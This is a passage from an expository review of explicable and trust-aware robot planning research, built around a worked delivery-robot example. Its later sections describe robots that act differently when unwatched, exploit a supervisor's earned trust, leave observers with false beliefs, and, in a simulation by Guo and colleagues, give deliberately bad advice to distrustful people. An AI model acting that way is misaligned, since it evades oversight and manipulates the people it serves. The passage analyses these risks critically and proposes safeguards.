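These scores can change the route even though λ stays fixed. Let the expectation distance be one minus the score, and let λ be 20 minutes per unit. A planner that assumes a fixed belief gets sums of 21.5 for the detour and 20.5 for the direct corridor, so it takes the corridor. A planner that anticipates the change in belief predicts that the detour will look less strange after the first turn. Its sums are 18.7 for the detour and 19.9 for the corridor, so it takes the detour.

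The formula as Hanni and Zhang print it penalizes surprising but informative actions too little, because it scores each action with the belief that the person holds *after* seeing it. The turn away from the corridor would then score 0.50 instead of 0.18, although it surprised the supervisor. In this example, the robot would take the detour at any λ up to about 38, whereas scoring each action with her earlier belief puts the limit at about 24.

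In simulated block-stacking problems with 16 possible models, the predicted belief moved gradually towards the robot's true model, even when up to 40 per cent of the observations were wrong. Hanni and Zhang compared plans on four problems. The active plans cost the same as the optimal plans and scored at least as high, while ordinary explicable plans cost one or two units more and scored lower. The active plan was therefore best or equal best on both cost and score in every problem. Any positive λ would have selected it, so these tests provide no evidence about the weight.

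### The taxi study

Hanni and Zhang then tested the method with 60 people recruited online. Each participant monitored a taxi that had to pick up four of eight guests and bring them to a convention centre. Distant guests paid twice as much as nearby ones. The researchers said it was early morning, to make people think that traffic was light, but it was actually heavy, which only the taxi knew. Twenty people saw each of three schedules, one pick-up at a time, and said after each one what they thought the traffic was like:

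| Schedule | Guests | Payoff | Score | What people concluded about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Two distant, two nearby | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed views |
| Explicable | Four distant | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light |
| Active | One distant, three nearby | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy |

The active schedule led people to the right conclusion and reduced the payoff by only one unit. The optimal schedule alternated between distant and nearby guests, so people could not clearly infer the traffic from it. This is fairly good evidence that people revise their model of an agent while they watch it, and that the order and choice of actions affect what they learn.

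It is weaker evidence that the planner balances the two aims well. Hanni and Zhang choose the plan with the highest value of score − γ × cost. Treating payoff as negative cost, the active schedule beats the optimal one if

0.143 + 4.2γ > 0.123 + 5.2γ, so γ < 0.02

and it beats the explicable one if

0.143 + 4.2γ > 0.161 − 2.4γ, so γ > 0.018/6.6 ≈ 0.0027

Expressed as λ = 1/γ, these limits are the 50 and about 367 from the earlier discussion of switching points. Hanni and Zhang describe γ only as "a weighting factor" and do not give its value. The highest suitable value is about seven times the lowest, so many settings would work, but readers can't tell whether they chose one beforehand or adjusted it until the active schedule came out best. The calculation also covers only three of the 1,680 ways to pick up four of eight guests in order, and another schedule might score better at some of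 these weights.

Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The active schedule did better than the optimal one (p = 0.016) and the explicable one (p = 0.064). Hanni and Zhang call both differences significant at a threshold of 0.10, but only the difference from the optimal schedule is significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. They were somewhat surprised that the active schedule seemed easier to follow than the explicable one. The reported results don't include a direct rating of how expected each pick-up was, so the claim that the active schedule is about as explicable rests on the computed scores.

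### Telling people or showing them

Explanation works well when a few facts account for the odd behaviour. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports the search-and-rescue study in more detail. Most people who asked for an explanation went on to judge the plan correctly. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But these explanations corrected a simple map, and explaining a robot's motor controller may be harder.

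Counting facts is a crude measure of how much an explanation burdens someone. In another part of the study, people had to justify routes to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 participants who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. Another 10 were asked to be brief, and most of their explanations contained only the necessary differences. The researchers suggest that people listed everything because there were few differences and no time pressure. If so, a few extra facts add almost no burden when nobody is rushed, and a fixed penalty per fact is too high in that situation and perhaps too low in an emergency. Many participants in the first group also added notes in their own words, so people may want more than a list of corrections.

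Showing through action avoids this burden, but it is slower and less precise. The supervisor has to watch several steps before the detour makes sense, and until then she may think the robot is broken. Some facts also can't be shown through action. Opening a door proves that it was unlocked, but a robot could avoid a corridor for many reasons.

Both methods depend on what the robot knows about its supervisor. MEGA assumes that the robot knows her mental model exactly and that she believes every fact it tells her. If the robot is unsure whether she knows about the speed limit, it can tell her, which at worst sends one unnecessary message. Active explicable planning needs only a list of possible models, but the list must include the right one, and ten uncertain facts produce 1,024 models. The supervisor might conclude that the robot has a faulty wheel and go to switch it off. If no model on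 the list includes a faulty wheel, the planner will wrongly predict that she has learned about the speed limit.

Neither method is designed to leave people with true beliefs. A plan scores well if it matches what people believe at each step, so confirming a false belief raises the score as much as confirming a true one. The explicable taxi schedule had the highest score of the three and left people thinking that traffic was light. The planner chose the active schedule, which was more truthful, only because driving far in heavy traffic is expensive. At a λ above 367, it would have chosen the explicable schedule instead, which would have lost money and misled observers.

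Short explanations can also mislead. After hearing about the first half of the corridor, the supervisor still believes the robot can move quickly through the second half. That doesn't matter for this delivery, but Chakraborti and colleagues note that a minimal explanation for one plan can undo the justification for another. They describe a longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever the robot explains later.

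A designer who wants people to understand the robot could include that aim in the objective. For cases where the observer is unsure of the agent's model, the textbook by Sreedharan and colleagues proposes a term for the probability that she assigns to the true model. This term would favour the taxi schedule that revealed the heavy traffic, even if that schedule performed somewhat worse than the misleading one. It would also add another weight, which sets how much task performance to give up for a true belief.

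## Adjusting the weight during interaction

A supervisor who has worked with the delivery robot for a month may check on it less often than she did on the first day, and the detour may no longer bother her. A λ that suited the first day may then be too high. Several methods therefore adjust the balance between task cost and human expectations as the person and robot work together.

### Earning trust before using it

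In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021) tie the balance to the supervisor's trust, which they define as her willingness to make herself vulnerable because she expects the robot to behave well. She shows trust by not watching the robot, or by letting it continue when she sees it do something odd. They divide trust into levels, four in their tests, and give each level a probability ω that she watches, which is lower at higher levels of trust.

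The robot makes its decisions in two stages. For each task, an ordinary planner prepares three plans: the cheapest fully expected plan, the robot's own optimal plan, and a balanced plan in between, such as the one with the lowest weighted sum. A higher-level Markov decision process then chooses among them. Its state is the current trust level, which changes after each task:

- After a fully expected plan, trust rises by one level.
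- After any other plan, trust also rises by one level if the supervisor did not watch, because all she learns is that the robot reached its goal.
- If she did watch, trust may stay the same or fall by one level. It is more likely to stay the same if the plan was more explicable.

The average cost of choosing a plan is

(1 − ω) × cost of the whole plan + ω × cost if she watches

Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that if the human is watching, she will at some point stop any plan she does not fully expect. The cost is then that of the actions up to that point plus a penalty for not reaching the goal. For each trust level, the higher-level process picks the plan that minimises the total cost of this task and all later ones, with later costs counting for less.

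The higher-level choice contains no λ, but its effect is similar to lowering λ as trust grows. In most of the settings that Zahedi and Sreedharan tried for an office robot, the best policy was to use the expected plan at the two lower levels of trust and the optimal plan at the two higher ones. They also tested a Mars rover whose observer believed the rover's optimal plans were impossible. The rover followed expected plans at every level of trust except the highest. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an average total cost of 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always did what the observer expected.

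### What an interruption costs

Suppose the supervisor stops the delivery robot whenever she sees it on the detour, and each interruption adds 12 minutes. If the chance of an interruption is p, the detour takes 10 + 12p minutes on average, and the direct corridor takes 18. For a single delivery, the direct corridor is better if

10 + 12p > 18, so p > 2/3

If behaving as expected also saves 4 minutes in later tasks, because she checks on the robot less often, the direct corridor is better if

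10 + 12p > 18 − 4, so p > 1/3

The higher-level process can calculate the later saving instead of assuming it. From their participants' choices, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated how often people watch at each trust level. The following table applies those estimates to the delivery robot. It assumes that trust always falls when she catches the robot on the detour, and that each later trip counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before:

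| Trust level | Chance she watches | Average time by the detour (minutes) | Later saving from the direct corridor (minutes) | Best route for one trip | Best route over many trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 72% | 18.7 | 2.3 | Direct | Direct |
| Second | 64% | 17.7 | 4.2 | Detour | Direct |
| Third | 52% | 16.3 | 3.8 | Detour | Direct |
| Highest | 23% | 12.8 | 0.9 | Detour | Detour |

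A robot that makes one trip should take the direct corridor only if the supervisor's trust is at the lowest level. A robot that makes many trips should take the direct corridor until her trust reaches the highest level.

An explanation can remove most of this trade-off. Zahedi and Sreedharan count a plan as fully expected if the robot has explained it well enough. If a one-minute message about the speed limit is enough, the fastest expected plan is the detour with the message, which takes 11 minutes. This plan is better than the unexplained detour whenever p exceeds 1/12, as it does at every level in the table. Slow but familiar behaviour is therefore a sensible way to earn trust mainly when the robot can't explain itself quickly.

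### The trust study

Zahedi and Sreedharan tested the method with 79 people, nearly all of them students at their university. Each participant supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds as it moved around a grid to reach a place or fetch coffee. The participant's map differed from the robot's. In each round, participants could either watch the robot or label images for extra points.

A participant earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal and another 100 for labelling images. They earned 50 points for stopping the robot and lost 200 if it failed. Someone who would stop every failing plan should therefore watch only if they think the chance of failure is above 40 per cent. After each round, participants answered four questions about their trust, and the answers determined the robot's next task.

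The researchers compared four robots. The trust-aware robot used expected plans at the two lower levels and optimal plans at the two higher ones. Of the other three, one always used expected plans, one always used optimal plans, and one chose between the two at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the last round was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the one that always used optimal plans. Trust in the trust-aware robot was significantly higher than in either of these two (p = 0.032 and p = 0.0008, in one-tailed tests).

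Trust in both the trust-aware robot and the always-expected robot rose significantly over the ten rounds. It rose more for the always-expected robot, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.149). Zahedi and Sreedharan take this to mean that their method builds trust about as well as always behaving as expected. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the test involved only 28 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

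The exclusions also weaken the comparisons. The researchers left out everyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of its behaviour. This reduced each two-group comparison from 41–44 people to 28–31. People who trust a robot watch it less, so the rule probably also removed some of the most trusting participants, and perhaps more from some groups than from others.

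Plans and monitoring cost an average of 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the always-expected one, but most of this gap probably comes from the task that people saw at the highest trust level, where the expected plan cost 500 and the optimal plan 19. In the other three tasks, the expected plans cost 8, 12 and 17, and the optimal plans cost 6, 6 and 8. The published standard deviation for the always-expected group, 4,045, is too large to be right, since ten rounds could cost at most about 5,030. The study is reasonable evidence that a robot gains more trust by starting with expected behaviour than by ignoring expectations, but it is little help in estimating how much a typical robot would save.

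### Surprise that fades with repetition

The textbook's model of fading surprise, with its constant factor (here g), comes from Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*. They reason that each time the robot repeats an odd plan, there is some chance that the person has stopped minding it. Over T repetitions, the penalties add up to

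first penalty × (1 − g^T) / (1 − g)

With g = 0.9, the total penalty can't exceed ten times the first penalty, but the extra time taken by a slow but expected plan grows without limit as the robot repeats it. For example, at λ = 1.5, the detour's extra surprise counts as 10.5 minutes on the first trip and at most 105 minutes in total, while the direct corridor takes 8 minutes longer on every trip. If the robot must use one route throughout, the direct corridor is better for up to six trips and the detour is better for seven or more.

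Fading surprise and growing trust both favour the detour in the long run, but they imply different starting routes. If surprise fades, a robot with many trips ahead should start with the detour, because the supervisor can only get used to it by seeing it, and taking the direct corridor for the first few weeks merely postpones her surprise. If odd behaviour reduces her trust, the robot should start with the direct corridor.

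Kulkarni and colleagues did not test the fading on people. The trust study provides some indirect evidence. Trust in the robot that always used optimal plans hardly changed between the first round and the tenth (p = 0.849), which suggests that people don't quickly come to trust a robot whose behaviour stays odd. But they might still become less surprised by it, and the study did not measure surprise.

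Repetition can also make it worthwhile to change the robot's surroundings. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a robot waiter whose customers expect it to go between two tables, where it can't fit. Barriers between the tables would make them expect the longer route instead. Their planner weighs the one-off cost of such changes against the surprise and the task cost over all repetitions. In a simulation, the planner installed the barriers when the robot might serve each customer ten times, but not when it would serve each customer only once.

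More repetitions do not always make a change worthwhile. In a simulated delivery problem with trucks, the observer thought the driver could stay in the truck during loading. The available changes required the driver to get out first, which made the behaviour less surprising but lengthened the plan every time. With 50 repetitions, the planner made no changes at any of the weights tested, because the extra plan length added up over the repetitions while the observer's surprise faded.

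### Human influence that fades without feedback

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, let a person influence a learning agent by pressing one button for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict this feedback for each action in each state. One way to use the prediction is to maximise

task reward + β × predicted approval

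This has the same form as the weighted sum, with β in place of λ. Two other techniques do not change the reward and use the prediction only when the agent chooses its next action. *Action biasing* adds the predicted approval to the agent's own estimate of how good each action is. *Control sharing* makes the agent take, with a fixed probability, the action that has the highest predicted approval.

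In Knox and Stone's first experiments, training took place beforehand, and most of the techniques shrank β by a set factor after each run. They then developed a version in which people can give feedback at any time. The person's influence increases in situations where she has recently trained the agent and slowly decreases where she has not. If the supervisor pressed the disapproval button each time the robot turned away from the corridor, the robot would soon avoid the detour but would gradually return to it after she stopped.

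A person's influence is temporary here because only the task reward defines the best behaviour. Feedback helps the agent learn faster but is not meant to determine its final behaviour. In explicable planning, λ stays above zero because matching expectations is itself a goal, and the robot may keep giving up task reward to match them even after it has learned everything about the task. Another difference is that approval expresses what a person prefers rather than what they expect.

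Action biasing and control sharing gave the best results in tests on driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Adding approval to the reward worked less well, and in the pole task it did not significantly improve learning. Knox and Stone measured only task performance, and a weighted sum in explicable planning is meant to give up some of that performance, so these results aren't evidence against using one.

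Their way of varying the influence could still be useful for λ. The robot would use a higher λ in places where someone has recently objected to its behaviour. But silence is hard to interpret. The supervisor may be satisfied, may have given up, or may have stopped watching because she trusts the robot.

### Learning a person's values on the job

A robot can also estimate a person's weights from the choices she makes during the work, instead of asking her about pairs of routes beforehand. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied this in a simulated search for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, an agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced health. The agent estimated how much each participant cared about health relative to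 time.

It updated the estimate with Bayes' rule after every choice. The calculation assumes that people follow a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, t, and otherwise decide for themselves:

probability of following the recommendation = t + (1 − t) × q

Here q is the probability that the person would have chosen the recommended action anyway, which depends on her weights. Suppose q is 0.9 if she cares mostly about health and 0.2 if she cares mostly about time, and both are equally likely at first. With t = 0.7, if she follows advice to send the armoured robot, the probability that she cares mostly about health rises only from 0.50 to 0.56, so the agent learns little when someone who trusts it complies. If she rejects the advice, the probability falls to 0.11.

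These weights compare two results of the task, health and time. Neither concerns what the person expects the agent to do, so the study did not estimate λ. The method could estimate it if the robot proposed a route before each delivery and the supervisor, knowing how long each route takes, accepted it or chose another.

Bhat and Shi ran two experiments with 54 students in total. Each student worked with three agents. One did not learn, one learned the student's weights but kept its own when making recommendations, and one learned the student's weights and adopted them. In the first experiment, with 30 people, learning started from a good estimate based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 people, it started from no information:

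| Experiment and measure | No learning | Learned but not adopted | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: intention to rely on the agent (7-point scale) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| No starting information: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No starting information: intention to rely on the agent (7-point scale) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |

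When the agent lacked a good starting estimate, adopting the person's weights raised trust significantly. People also followed about 36 of that agent's 40 recommendations, compared with 28 or 29 of the other agents'. Team performance did not differ significantly. When the agent had a good starting estimate, adapting brought no measurable benefit. This suggests that adapting helps mainly by correcting a bad initial weight. A designer choosing λ might therefore gain more from finding a good value for the group than from adjusting it to each person, at least if the people are as similar as these students.

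### How much a robot can know about trust

Trust-aware planning assumes that the robot knows the supervisor's trust level. In the study by Zahedi and Sreedharan, participants reported their trust by answering four questions after every round, but few people would do this after every delivery. The robot could instead infer trust from whether the supervisor watches it, though the first few observations are weak evidence. If all four trust levels in the earlier table are equally likely at first and she ignores three trips in a row, the probability that her trust is at the highest level rises from 25 to only 72 per cent. She may also have ignored the trips because she was busy.

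But rough estimates may be good enough. In the delivery example, one wrong choice of route adds 2 to 4 minutes to the total, depending on the trust level. Zahedi and Sreedharan also found that most changes to the monitoring probabilities and other settings didn't change the best policy. They suggest treating trust as a hidden state that the robot is uncertain about, so that it could take the efficient plan only when it is confident enough.

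### A weight that keeps moving

A robot that changes its behaviour as λ changes may be harder to predict, although predictability is part of what people wanted from it. In an experiment by Bhat and Shi where learning started from a good estimate, people intended to rely less on the agent that adopted their weights than on the one that did not learn (p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adapting agent seem unpredictable. They did not measure predictability, and the difference in intended reliance was the only significant one among several outcomes, so it could be a chance result.

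The trust-aware policy for the delivery robot has a similar problem. Once the supervisor's trust reaches the highest level, the robot takes the detour until she catches it. It then takes the direct corridor once, which restores her trust, and returns to the detour. Over many trips, it takes the detour about 81 per cent of the time, and she interrupts about one trip in five. When she checks on the robot, she finds it on the detour two-thirds of the time.

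One ordinary trip is unlikely to restore the supervisor's trust every time. The higher-level process tracks only the current trust level, so it does not distinguish a supervisor who has caught the robot thirty times from one who has caught it once. The experiment's ten rounds were too few to reveal this.

To adapt without switching back and forth, the robot could change λ only after strong evidence, keep the new value for a while and announce the change. Knox and Stone list steady behaviour among the aims of their method, because people find it harder to give good feedback to an agent that keeps changing. They also want the agent to respond quickly and visibly to feedback, so a designer has to balance steadiness with responsiveness.

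### Trust that the robot can exploit

A robot may look dishonest if it earns its supervisor's trust and then uses the freedom that trust gives it. If it could tell whether she was watching, it would do best on each trip by taking the direct corridor when she watches (18 minutes instead of 22) and the detour when she doesn't (10 instead of 18).

Whether this harms her depends on whether she would have been right to stop the robot. If she stopped it on the detour, she would be mistaken, because she doesn't know about the speed limit and would probably approve of the route if she did. But if the robot took a shortcut through a room it should stay out of, her checks might be the only protection. The cost formula treats both cases alike, because it counts an interruption as a loss to the robot whether or not she had a good reason.

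Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, so nothing terrible happens when nobody is watching. They acknowledge that this may be false and suggest adding a large penalty for failures while the robot is unwatched, so that it doesn't seek complete trust. But in their model, the robot can avoid gaining trust only by doing something odd while the human watches. It would then be manipulating her into trusting it less, when it could simply tell her that it sometimes makes mistakes.

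A robot may even benefit from being distrusted. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. It compares the assumption that people with low trust ignore the advice and decide for themselves with the assumption that they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

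If the robot assumes that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends, it gives them bad advice on purpose. Suppose someone follows its advice 20 per cent of the time and otherwise does the reverse. Good advice leads to the right action 20 per cent of the time, and bad advice 80 per cent. Bad advice also reduces trust further, so the person does the opposite more reliably. In the simulations, a wrong recommendation affected the person's trust twice as much as a right one, so the robot could reach strong distrust, which was also useful to it, faster than strong trust.

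Guo and colleagues corrected most of this by adding a reward for gaining trust, which is large at first and shrinks over time. When trust started at 0.67, the correction had almost no effect on the mission score. When trust started at 0.33, the correction raised average final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowered the average mission score from −768 to −833. The robot could also still mislead people at the last site, because no later interactions depended on their trust. When the robot assumed that distrustful people decide for themselves, it did not manipulate them even without the extra reward.

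The simulations involved no people, so they don't show how often anyone would do the opposite of what a robot advises. They do show that a planner can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it, if trust counts in its objective only through its effect on the task. Trust-aware planning treats trust the same way. Sreedharan and colleagues warn in the preface to their textbook that trust can become a weapon, and want designers to build systems that understand people's mental models without exploiting them. For the delivery robot, designers could rule out deliberate attempts to lower trust and give the supervisor a record of the routes it took while she wasn't watching.
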